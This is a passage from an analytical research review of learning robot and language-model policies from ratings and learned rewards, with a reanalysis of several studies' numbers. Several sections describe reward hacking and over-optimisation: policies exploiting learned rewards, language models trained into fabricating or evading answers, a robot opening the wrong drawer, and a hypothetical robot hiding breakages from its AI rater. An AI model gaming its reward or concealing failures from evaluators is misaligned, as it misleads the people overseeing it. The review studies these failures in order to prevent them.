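None of these papers reports which classes the final policies would earn, although the simulated teacher could grade them with no extra effort. Kharyal and colleagues list their teacher's thresholds. For walker-walk, after the early classes have merged, the thresholds are returns of 30, 60, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 and 800. These give ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, so a rollout with a return of 737 belongs to class 8.

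Applying the thresholds for each task to the average returns gives the following classes:

| Task | Top class | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walker-walk | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| walker-stand | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| cheetah-run | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| quadruped-walk | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| quadruped-run | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| humanoid-stand | 13 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

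R4's average return doesn't reach the top class in any task. On walker-walk, R4 and QPA share a class even though their returns differ by 109 points. On cheetah-run, SURF and QPA are in different classes although their returns differ by less than six points.

The class of an average return is only a rough guide to the classes of individual rollouts. R4's final returns on walker-walk have a mean of 737 and a standard deviation of 173. Suppose they came from 50 rollouts. If 40 rollouts returned 823 and ten returned 390, the mean and standard deviation would match, and 80% of the rollouts would be in the top class. But they would also match if 45 rollouts returned 795 and five returned 217, and then none would be in the top class. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to apply the thresholds to each rollout before averaging.

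## What do experiments with human and AI teachers show?

The only way to learn which class a human teacher would give a rollout is to show them the rollout and ask, because they have no list of thresholds that a program could apply. The same holds for an AI model that rates images.

Experiments with people are fairly rare. According to Kharyal and colleagues, Muslimani and Taylor reviewed preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than their authors. For rating-based learning, most of the human evidence comes from two small studies.

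### Half an hour of teaching

White and colleagues recruited 20 people and gave each one a simulated robot to teach. Seven taught Cheetah, a two-legged robot that should run right as fast as possible. Seven taught Swimmer, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person taught their robot for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with preferences, in random order. They judged clips lasting one or two seconds, and there were only two rating classes. None of the participants knew these robots, so the researchers first showed them videos of desired and undesired behaviour.

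For Cheetah and Swimmer, the instructions matched the benchmark's built-in reward, and White and colleagues graded the policies by environment return. Ratings did at least as well as preferences. When one of the researchers was the teacher, ratings did better on both robots, but each method was run only once per robot.

In Cheetah, one participant's ratings produced a policy with a return below −10, while the other policies, whether trained from ratings or preferences, usually ended above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task. They argue that looking at people who did reasonably well may be more meaningful, so they also plot the average of the best three of the seven participants. On that plot, ratings consistently outperform preferences.

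I wouldn't put much weight on the second plot, since it selects teachers by the very outcome that the experiment measures.

Selecting the best three of seven runs also favours the method with more variable results. If seven returns come from a bell curve, the best three average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. So if two methods have the same mean but standard deviations of 20 and 10, the first will appear about 8 points better. Ratings produced the worst run on Cheetah, so they may well be the more variable method there. The median of all seven participants would have limited the influence of one bad run without discarding three others.

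Participants gave ratings faster than preferences, at 14.03 a minute compared with 8.7, so half an hour yielded about 420 ratings or 260 preferences. The gap was widest on Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating because the two clips often looked nearly the same. But each preference covers two clips, so people who compared clips judged about 17 clips a minute, more than people who rated them one at a time.

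The study used only two rating classes, so a rating carried no more information than a preference, and the study didn't test the richer scales that are supposed to be an advantage of ratings. Two classes may also have been a poor choice. In a separate test on Cheetah, one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Scales of three to seven classes all did better than scales of two or eight.

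In the questionnaires, participants found giving ratings less demanding and less discouraging than giving preferences, and felt more successful doing it, but they liked the two methods equally. They answered soon after their 30-minute sessions, and the program then kept training without them until it reached 4 million steps, so their sense of success doesn't measure how good the final policy was.

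### Judging a backflip

White and colleagues ran the Hopper policies trained on feedback from all six participants and published the best one from each method. They judged the backflips themselves, from videos, and preferred the one learned from ratings. They concluded that Hopper could learn a backflip from either kind of feedback.

This test measures behaviour directly, which is what researchers in the field say they care about, but the evidence is weak. The judges had invented one of the two methods, and they don't describe any attempt to hide which method produced each video. The best of six policies is also a poor guide to what a typical teacher would get, and White and colleagues don't report how many of the twelve policies managed a backflip.

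The six participants were the obvious people to judge the finished policy. Each had just spent half an hour sorting clips of Hopper into two classes, and at the study's average speed, rating ten of its rollouts would have taken less than a minute.

### Ratings that disagree with the return

Kharyal and colleagues worked with eight people, seven of whom listed expertise in some area of computing. Seven people rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, which this time only had to hop forward. The clips came from a separate agent's training. Reacher clips were whole episodes of 50 steps. Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps, because 50 were too few to judge the behaviour. Participants could skip a clip if they were unsure.

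For each person and task, the researchers used each method to fit five rewards to 100 ratings, then trained a new agent on each reward. The table shows the agents' average environment returns with standard deviations.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |

R4's lead is large in both tasks. The published statistics for Hopper are consistent with six observations per method, correctly counting one per participant. Those for Reacher are consistent with only five observations per method, although seven people gave ratings. Perhaps the table predates the last two participants.

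Participants also gave ratings that RbRL handles badly. They used a little over six classes on average and spread their ratings very unevenly across them. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since real teachers will probably rate the same way.

Kharyal and colleagues found that participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. They see this as a strength, because human feedback can capture preferences that the environment reward leaves out. Yet they evaluate the policies by that reward. If a participant gave smooth movement more weight than it has in the environment reward, a policy that learned this preference could earn a lower return and look like a failure.

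One reply is that the instructions gave participants a shared goal. For Reacher, participants were told that the arm should move to the target and stay there, and that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement. The instructions also included a rough order of quality, from staying near the target throughout down to never approaching it. For Hopper, an immediate fall ranked lowest and several hops in a row ranked highest. Because participants shared a goal, a large difference in return probably reflects a difference they would notice.

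The return alone may not be enough to predict a rating. A Hopper episode can last 1,000 steps but ends early if the robot falls. The best clip that participants rated earned 826 in at most 200 steps, or at least 4 per step. A robot that hops at about that pace and falls after 340 steps gets a return of about 1,410, which is R4's average. A robot that earns 1.41 per step and stays up for the whole episode gets the same return. A teacher who had read the instructions might well rate the two differently.

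Ratings may also differ for similar returns because people rate inconsistently. To test this, the researchers would need to have people rate some clips twice, which the protocol they describe doesn't include. If most of the disagreement is inconsistency, the return may be a steadier measure of the policy than any single rating.

Reacher allows a rough check on whether the policies were good enough, because the rated clips are whole episodes and their returns can be compared directly with the policies' returns. The clips' returns averaged −13.3, with a standard deviation of 9.0, and ranged from −45.0 to −2.9. R4's policies averaged −27.7, about one and a half standard deviations below the clips' average. RbRL's averaged −44.6, about as low as the worst clip.

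If participants' ratings even loosely followed the return, they would probably have put a typical rollout from R4's policies in one of their lower classes. A few very bad agents may have lowered the average, and the return may not capture everything participants liked. But R4 can clearly outperform RbRL and still produce policies that don't satisfy the people who taught them. Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't fully explain the low return, since R4 reached only −19.9 in Reacher with a simulated teacher.

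Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload survey, using a scale from 1 to 7. Overall workload averaged 2.05, and mental demand and effort each averaged 2.29. The first three participants did not take the survey because the researchers introduced it partway through, and no participants gave preferences instead of ratings for comparison. Participants rated their own success at 4.86. As in White and colleagues' study, this score reflects how well they thought they had done their own task, not how well the robot did.

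### Gemini as the teacher

Luu and colleagues took their ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which first described the images and then chose a rating class based on its description. For the household chores in ALFRED, Gemini received a sequence of images and the names of the agent's actions. The prompt defined "good" as a completed task, "average" as partial progress or a critical step, and "bad" as an uncompleted task.

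In MetaWorld's robot-arm tasks, the researchers removed the robot from each image before Gemini rated it. This made the object easier to assess but limited what the ratings could measure. If one policy opens a drawer gently and another yanks it open, the final images look the same, so Gemini has no basis for rating the gentler policy higher.

Luu and colleagues graded the policies by each benchmark's success rate, averaged over three runs. They tested three MetaWorld tasks and 20 ALFRED tasks, which they grouped into four types. ERL-VLM beat the other methods based on vision-language models in six of the seven comparisons. In the seventh, opening a drawer, a method that asked Gemini for preferences did about equally well.

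That preference-based method learned almost nothing in ALFRED. The experiment allowed 1,500 queries, or 75 per task, and Luu and colleagues argue that 75 preferences provide too little information. ERL-VLM even beat training on the environment's own reward at picking up and putting down objects. That reward is sparse in ALFRED, so it gives the agent little guidance during a task.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm. A person steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task, Gemini rated images from them, and the policy trained only on these recordings. The table compares the method's success rates with those of behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrations, and a sparse-reward method, which gives a reward of 1 at the end of each demonstration.

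| Method | Sweep bowl | Open drawer | Pick up banana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Sparse reward | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| ERL-VLM | 73% | 60% | 47% |

The averages and standard deviations are consistent with three sets of ten attempts per task. If the researchers counted this way, ERL-VLM succeeded in 54 of 90 attempts and the sparse-reward method in 37. Each task had too few attempts to show on its own which method is better, but the combined difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

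Gemini and the benchmark often disagree, so we can't infer from a policy's success rate how Gemini would rate it. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate images from expert runs ten times, then compared its "good" and "bad" ratings with the benchmark's record of success and failure. The two agreed 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, but only 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for kicking a ball into a goal.

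These percentages were well below 100 and varied little between repeats, which suggests that many of Gemini's errors are systematic. Luu and colleagues instead take the small variation as a sign that Gemini's inconsistencies are minor. Asking Gemini the same question more often wouldn't average out systematic errors, so a policy with a perfect success rate could still get many "bad" ratings from its own teacher.

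Gemini rated the agent's behaviour throughout training, but those ratings can't replace a test of the finished policy. The program drew segments for Gemini to rate at random from the replay buffer, so even the last session mixed the final policy's behaviour with clumsy attempts from much earlier in training.

### How many classes can an AI teacher use?

Luu and colleagues compared rating scales of two, three and four classes in two MetaWorld tasks. Two classes worked best for the puck task and three for the drawer task, while four made the results worse in both. They reason that a puck is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. With four classes, Gemini's ratings probably became more ambiguous and less consistent. Luu and colleagues expect more careful descriptions of the classes to help.

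*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fits that expectation. It uses a five-point scale with a written definition for each point, from no relevant change in the scene to a final state that meets every requirement. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the researchers trained a vision-language model to predict either plain success or five-step progress, then used its predictions as the reward. Progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward and much better than plain success. A continuous score did no better than five steps.

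The right number of classes seems to depend on how many the teacher can reliably tell apart. White and colleagues reached a similar view about people, who struggle to give each class a meaning when there are too many. A model trained on a clear definition of each class can use more classes than a model given only the words "very bad" to "good" in a prompt.

### Ratings as the reward itself

Lee and colleagues also train without a separate learned reward. At the end of each episode, an AI model scores the video from 1 to 5, and the policy trains on that score. Apart from discounting, maximising expected return then means maximising the mean class, one of the four criteria for satisfying a teacher. The policy can still exploit the rater's mistakes, though no longer those of a badly fitted reward function.

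Those mistakes were common in the models that Lee and colleagues tested. They had 22 models score 2,831 videos of real robots and compared the scores with labels that people had checked. Their own fine-tuned model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91, and the worst model by 1.61. Accuracy also depended heavily on the robot and scene. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.37 points on one collection of videos and 1.49 on another. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current raters may be more accurate.

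In a test on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues improved a policy already trained on demonstrations, using rewards from a person or one of two AI models. The person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
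| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance in either task. The gap between the two AI models on the toy monkey, 10 successes against 2, is less likely to be due to chance.

For the policy trained by a person, the success rate comes close to measuring whether the policy earns good ratings from its teacher, which the other studies don't test. The person gave each rollout one of two ratings, so if the same person judged the 20 final trials by the same standard, 75% of them earned the higher rating. The main text doesn't say who judged the trials. For the policies trained by AI models, success is a different standard from the five-point score, and the main results don't include the scores the models would give the final trials.

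With an AI teacher, we need to measure the policy's success rate as well as its ratings. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues report in *SOLE-R1* that today's strongest vision-language models often fail as evaluators when part of the scene is hidden or the situation is unfamiliar, and that policies can exploit these errors instead of solving the task. A table robot that learned to hide its breakages would earn good ratings, but its success rate would expose the problem.

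The table below lists how researchers graded the final policy in each experiment, and whether they report ratings of its rollouts by the teacher who trained it. None of the researchers clearly report such ratings.

| Study | Teacher | Yardstick | Teacher's ratings of final rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White and colleagues, Cheetah and Swimmer | 14 people | Environment return | None reported |
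| White and colleagues, Hopper backflip | 6 people | Researchers' view of videos | None reported |
| Kharyal and colleagues, Reacher and Hopper | 8 people | Environment return | None reported |
| Luu and colleagues, MetaWorld and ALFRED | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Benchmark success rate | None reported |
| Luu and colleagues, real arm | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success rate | None reported |
| Lee and colleagues, real arm | A person | Success in 20 trials | Possibly, if the same person judged the trials |
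| Lee and colleagues, real arm | RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Success in 20 trials | None in the main results |

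## Why can a reward that fits every rating produce behaviour the teacher rates badly?

Even a teacher who never makes a mistake can end up with a policy that earns bad ratings. The learned reward may fit every rating and still overvalue something the teacher never saw. It may also put the classes in the right order but space them incorrectly. Or the reward may be accurate, but the policy may fail to learn from it.

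### Behaviour that nobody rated

Suppose a teacher watches a two-legged robot take three walks of equal duration. The robot covers 1, 3 and 5 metres, stays upright each time, and gets ratings of 0, 1 and 2. A program fits a reward equal to the distance moved at each step, so the predicted return of a walk is its length. This reward orders all three walks correctly, so it has zero loss under R4. The robot can't walk farther than 5 metres in that time, but it can cover 7 metres by throwing itself forward and landing on its face. This lunge has the highest predicted return, so the best policy under this reward lunges every time, and the teacher rates every rollout 0.

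A reward equal to the distance, minus 10 for any fall, fits the same three ratings but gives the lunge a return of −3. Both rewards fit because no rated walk ended in a fall, and both belong to the set of zero-loss rewards in the theorem by Kharyal and colleagues. A hundred more ratings of upright walks would only confirm that farther is better, but one rating of a lunge would rule out the distance reward.

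Some errors in a reward do not have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. If we generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest learned reward, the constant does not change which one we keep.

Random noise isn't enough to cause a decline either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned reward $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward of an output that scores $\hat x$ is

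$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the error in the learned reward have equal variances, half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true reward. The policy still improves, though more slowly than its score suggests. The true reward falls only if something else goes wrong, such as an error that grows as the behaviour becomes more extreme.

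### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers have measured this problem mostly in language models, where they call it over-optimisation. The learned reward there usually comes from preferences rather than ratings, but the policy exploits it in the same way.

Gao and colleagues designed an experiment that many later studies have copied. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the teacher and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the result with the gold model. The labels and the final scores therefore came from the same source, unlike in the rating studies.

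They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They measured how far each optimised policy had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

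with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the learned reward goes on rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning, the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000, and it held up.

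For essays, the learned rewards were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Each reward in the human study of R4 was learned from 100 ratings. The 2,000 figure doesn't carry over to R4, because judging whether an arm has reached its target is much easier than judging an essay, but it shows how little a small set of ratings can determine about a reward in a complex domain.

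Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a gentler pattern. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against rewards learned by small Qwen and Llama models, with three runs for each of the four combinations, and graded the policies by the average of two gold reward models. They expressed all rewards in standard deviations and computed the share of the gain that was not real:

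$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in learned reward}}$$

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Part of the share may be ordinary noise, because if the learned and gold rewards were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, selecting for the learned reward would by itself give a share of 40%.

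The specific habits the policies picked up are harder to attribute to noise. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training against the Qwen-based reward raised this to between 97% and 100%. Policies trained against the Llama-based reward instead became evasive, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The two rewards led to these opposite kinds of bad behaviour even though they were trained on the same pool of labelled pairs and were equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 79.8%.

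Both rewards scored answers that went along with a user's false suggestion about the same as correct ones, so training didn't make the policies more prone to giving them. An error in the reward changes the policy when it makes bad behaviour score higher than the alternatives.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a steep fall in ratings. They trained policies to write stories, using AI judges that compared two new stories from the current policy for each prompt. A larger gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, had labelled the smaller judges' training data and rated the policies. In one run, the policy's rating peaked at 803 Elo points and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end of the run about 85% of the time.

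Ratings fell by an average of 130 points from peak to final when the judge reasoned before answering, and by 60 points when it gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges had been more accurate on human-written stories. However, Raychev and colleagues found no clear difference between the best policies from the two kinds of training when a different AI judge compared them. That judge preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons.

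With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Gao and colleagues found that larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results can hold if a larger policy moves away from its starting point faster.

A policy can earn a high gold rating and still have a fault that is visible only when its outputs are compared. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy had the same opening line. A teacher who rates one rollout at a time could also easily miss this repetition.

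### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a robot, which the success rate did not reveal. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained this policy further on two learned rewards: Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight video frames, and RoboReward 8B, the model that scores videos from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained it on the simulator's record of task completion. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts for each policy.

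| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Judged only by the success rate, training appeared to work. Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on a real robot arm, where Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. After training on the simulator's record, the rate was 10.0%.

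RoboReward gave the same average score to opening the wrong drawer as to success, about 4.8 out of 5. Robometer did slightly better. It gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so on average it had the order right. The wrong-drawer failures still increased, and Luo and colleagues explain why. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each trajectory the probability

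$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to its starting point, and a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over *all* of the starting policy's rollouts. The robot achieved very little in most of those rollouts, and the overall average was only 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both had average rewards well above that, so both became more common.

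We can check this with the published numbers. Failures other than wrong drawers must have had an average score of about 0.18. If every outcome received its average score, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would turn the starting mix into 30% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 47% other failures. The actual figures after training were 27%, 25% and 48%. I chose $\beta$ to match the size of the change, but that didn't guarantee that the proportions would be so close.

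Whether the policy improved depends on how the teacher rates failures. The share of bad ratings fell by 10 percentage points if the teacher rates every failed attempt "bad", but rose from 14% to 25% if the teacher rates an idle arm "neutral" and a wrongly opened drawer "bad".

### The right order with the wrong spacing

Now suppose the teacher has rated every kind of outcome, so the policy can't surprise anyone. A car can crash, drive slowly or drive well, and the teacher rates these outcomes 0, 1 and 2. The car can follow a fast policy, which is good 70% of the time and crashes the other 30%, or a slow policy, which is always slow. Two rewards that both fit the ratings give these expected returns:

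| Returns for crash, slow, good | Fast policy | Slow policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 7 | 9 |

Rewards that fit every rating rank individual drives the same way, but they can favour different policies. If a crash has return 0, a slow drive $v$ and a good drive 10, then a fast policy that drives well with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes beats the slow policy whenever $10p>v$. Any $v$ between 0 and 10 fits the ratings, so the ratings don't limit how often the car may crash.

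The table robot faced a similar choice. In practice, every method gives $v$ some value. With a large $k$, RbRL's bias towards even spacing would put $v$ near 5 and favour the fast policy. The logarithmic targets in Wu and colleagues' multi-task method would put it at 8.3 for a 50-step segment and favour the slow policy. R4 does not fix $v$, so the value depends on the network's starting weights, the penalty on large rewards and the rest of the rated set. The teacher should decide how much risk the car takes, but here that depends on the choice of loss function.

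The teacher might still accept the fast policy. Its mean class is higher (1.4 against 1), but 30% of its ratings are in the lowest class, compared with none for the other policy.

The spacing between rewards doesn't matter if some policy can drive well every time, because that policy has the highest expected return under every reward that fits the ratings. The spacing matters when trying for the best outcome risks causing the worst.

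### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Spacing also affects how fast a policy learns. Take a policy that produces one outcome with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, with returns $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the policy computes $p$ from an adjustable number with the usual softmax function, the slope of the expected return with respect to that number is

$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$$

Suppose a policy drives slowly 10% of the time and otherwise crashes. If crashing, driving slowly and driving well earn returns of 0, 1 and 10, the slope of the expected return is 0.09. If they earn 0, 9 and 10, the slope is 0.81, so the policy at first learns to avoid crashes nine times as fast. Later, suppose the policy drives well 10% of the time and otherwise drives slowly. The slope is now 0.81 with the first set of returns and 0.09 with the second, so the reward that sped up early learning now slows further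 improvement.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop this into a general theory for language models. They focus on the reward variance, which for a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The reward variance measures how widely the reward separates the outputs that the policy currently produces. For the two outcomes above, it equals $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$, so the slope is at most half the standard deviation. If the policy's outputs all score about the same, the slope is close to zero, however well the reward ranks them.

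Razin and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts and raised to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. They also prove that low variance keeps a small initial slope from steepening quickly. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, since neither can rise if the policy hardly changes.

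Razin and colleagues' second theorem compares rewards by accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that the reward puts in the right order. A perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a reward that gets almost every pair wrong can improve it quickly. The inaccurate reward in the proof scores one good output far above everything else and puts the rest in the wrong order, so the policy quickly learns to produce the good one. The proof assumes exact gradients and an idealised policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train well and others badly, though Razin and colleagues stress that they are not arguing against accuracy.

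To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and another AI model supplied the true reward. The five learned rewards differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own outputs. The researchers also flattened the true reward, moving its scores closer together but keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training. The table covers three of the five learned rewards.

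| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards produced a better policy than the true reward did. With enough training, though, the true quality of policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

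After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative sign means little, because the paper's rank correlations are consistent with a sample of six rewards, and one of them was the flattened reward, which is perfectly accurate but designed to slow training. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

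When learning from ratings, a flat reward is most dangerous at the start of training, when nearly everything the policy does is "bad". A reward can order the classes perfectly and still be almost flat within the lowest one. R4 doesn't require reward differences within a class, and RbRL's loss tends to remove them. R4's simulated teacher uses narrow low classes early in training, which may help because they force the reward to separate a robot that shuffles from one that lies still. Razin and colleagues' theorems cover language models and one family of training algorithms, so the exact rates don't apply to R4, which trains robots with a different algorithm.

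### Rating what the policy does now

The most direct way to correct the lunge is to show it to the teacher, which the online loop can do once the policy produces it. Rating the policy's current behaviour can also speed up learning. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, taking all the comparisons from the policy's own outputs doubled the variance.

Changing the reward itself is important. Raychev and colleagues' judges saw fresh stories throughout training but stayed the same, and the ratings still fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

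*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar benefit from correcting the reward model after every 100,000 training samples to account for the shift in the policy. On a summarising task, a gold model rated the resulting summaries above the reference ones 71.7% of the time, against 59.6% for standard training. Standard training with a new KL term reached 67.5%, so the reward corrections account for only part of the gain.

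Luo and colleagues show that a few labels can help predict failures before training begins. They labelled between 120 and 512 of the starting policy's attempts, scored them with the learned reward, and checked whether any kind of failure scored above the attempts it could replace. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It uses far fewer attempts than a training run, which takes 5,040, but it can't predict a lunge that the starting policy never makes.

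A reward adapted to one policy may also be useless for training the next. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used finished rewards to train new policies from scratch and found that some of them failed. The walking robot's reward might have learned to penalise lunging, but a new policy could roll instead, which the first one never did.

New ratings don't fix the spacing either, since the learned reward already gives the fast car's crashes the lowest return.

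### Penalising the unfamiliar

Another approach is to make the policy avoid behaviour whose reward is uncertain. A program can train several reward networks on the same ratings and subtract a penalty where they disagree. Suppose three networks give the 7-metre lunge returns of 7, 5 and 0. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.9. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves a return of 1.1, which is lower than the return for the 5-metre walk. This method needs no new ratings, so it is useful when the teacher has no time to give more.

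*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites several studies in which such caution reduced over-optimisation in language models. This caution fails when the networks share a mistake. If all three have learned that distance is good, they all predict a return of 7 for the lunge, so there is no penalty. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models built on the same pretrained model make correlated errors.

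The penalty also applies to good behaviour that is new. If the robot found a way to walk 6 metres without falling, the networks might disagree about that too.

Penalising disagreement between reward networks can make the spacing problem worse. Suppose three networks agree that a crash is worth 0 and a good drive 10, but score a slow drive 6, 9 and 9. The slow drive's average is 8, above the fast policy's 7, but subtracting the standard deviation of 1.4 lowers it to 6.6. The penalty then favours the policy that crashes, because the networks disagree only about slow driving.

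### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual safeguard in language models is a KL penalty or a fixed KL budget, which keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy. If the starting policy never lunges, a policy that stays close to it will rarely lunge.

How common a rare behaviour can become during training depends on the KL budget. If the starting policy lunges once in 1,000 attempts, training could raise that to nearly 4% under a budget of 0.1, and to 22% under a budget of 1. By comparison, choosing the best of 256 answers produces a KL divergence of up to about 4.5.

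Aouad and colleagues work out how the budget should depend on the amount of data. In their model, each possible output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons, of which a fraction $p$ of the outputs are relevant to any given prompt, the expected improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

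Two limits apply because a policy near its starting point can't select very strongly and can select for quality only among outputs that the labels cover. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, and the logarithm grows very slowly. If $2p$ is close to 1, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The proof depends only on how many outputs the labels cover, so it also works for ratings, with $M$ rated outputs in place of up to $2M$ compared ones.

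Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-$n$ with the best $n$ for each reward. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\ln M$, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The assumption of independent rewards is restrictive, because a label on one output then gives no evidence about any other. A robot's reward network can generalise from one walk to a slightly longer one, so ratings of robots may be more informative than this assumption allows.

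The evidence on how well the limit works is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't give a better policy at any given distance from the start. Wang and colleagues credit their penalty with keeping the gold reward from falling. Raychev and colleagues found that a tight limit can greatly lower the policy's peak performance. Their policy peaked at 357 Elo points with the strongest limit they compared and 1,122 with the weakest, though these runs were short and a decline might have come later.

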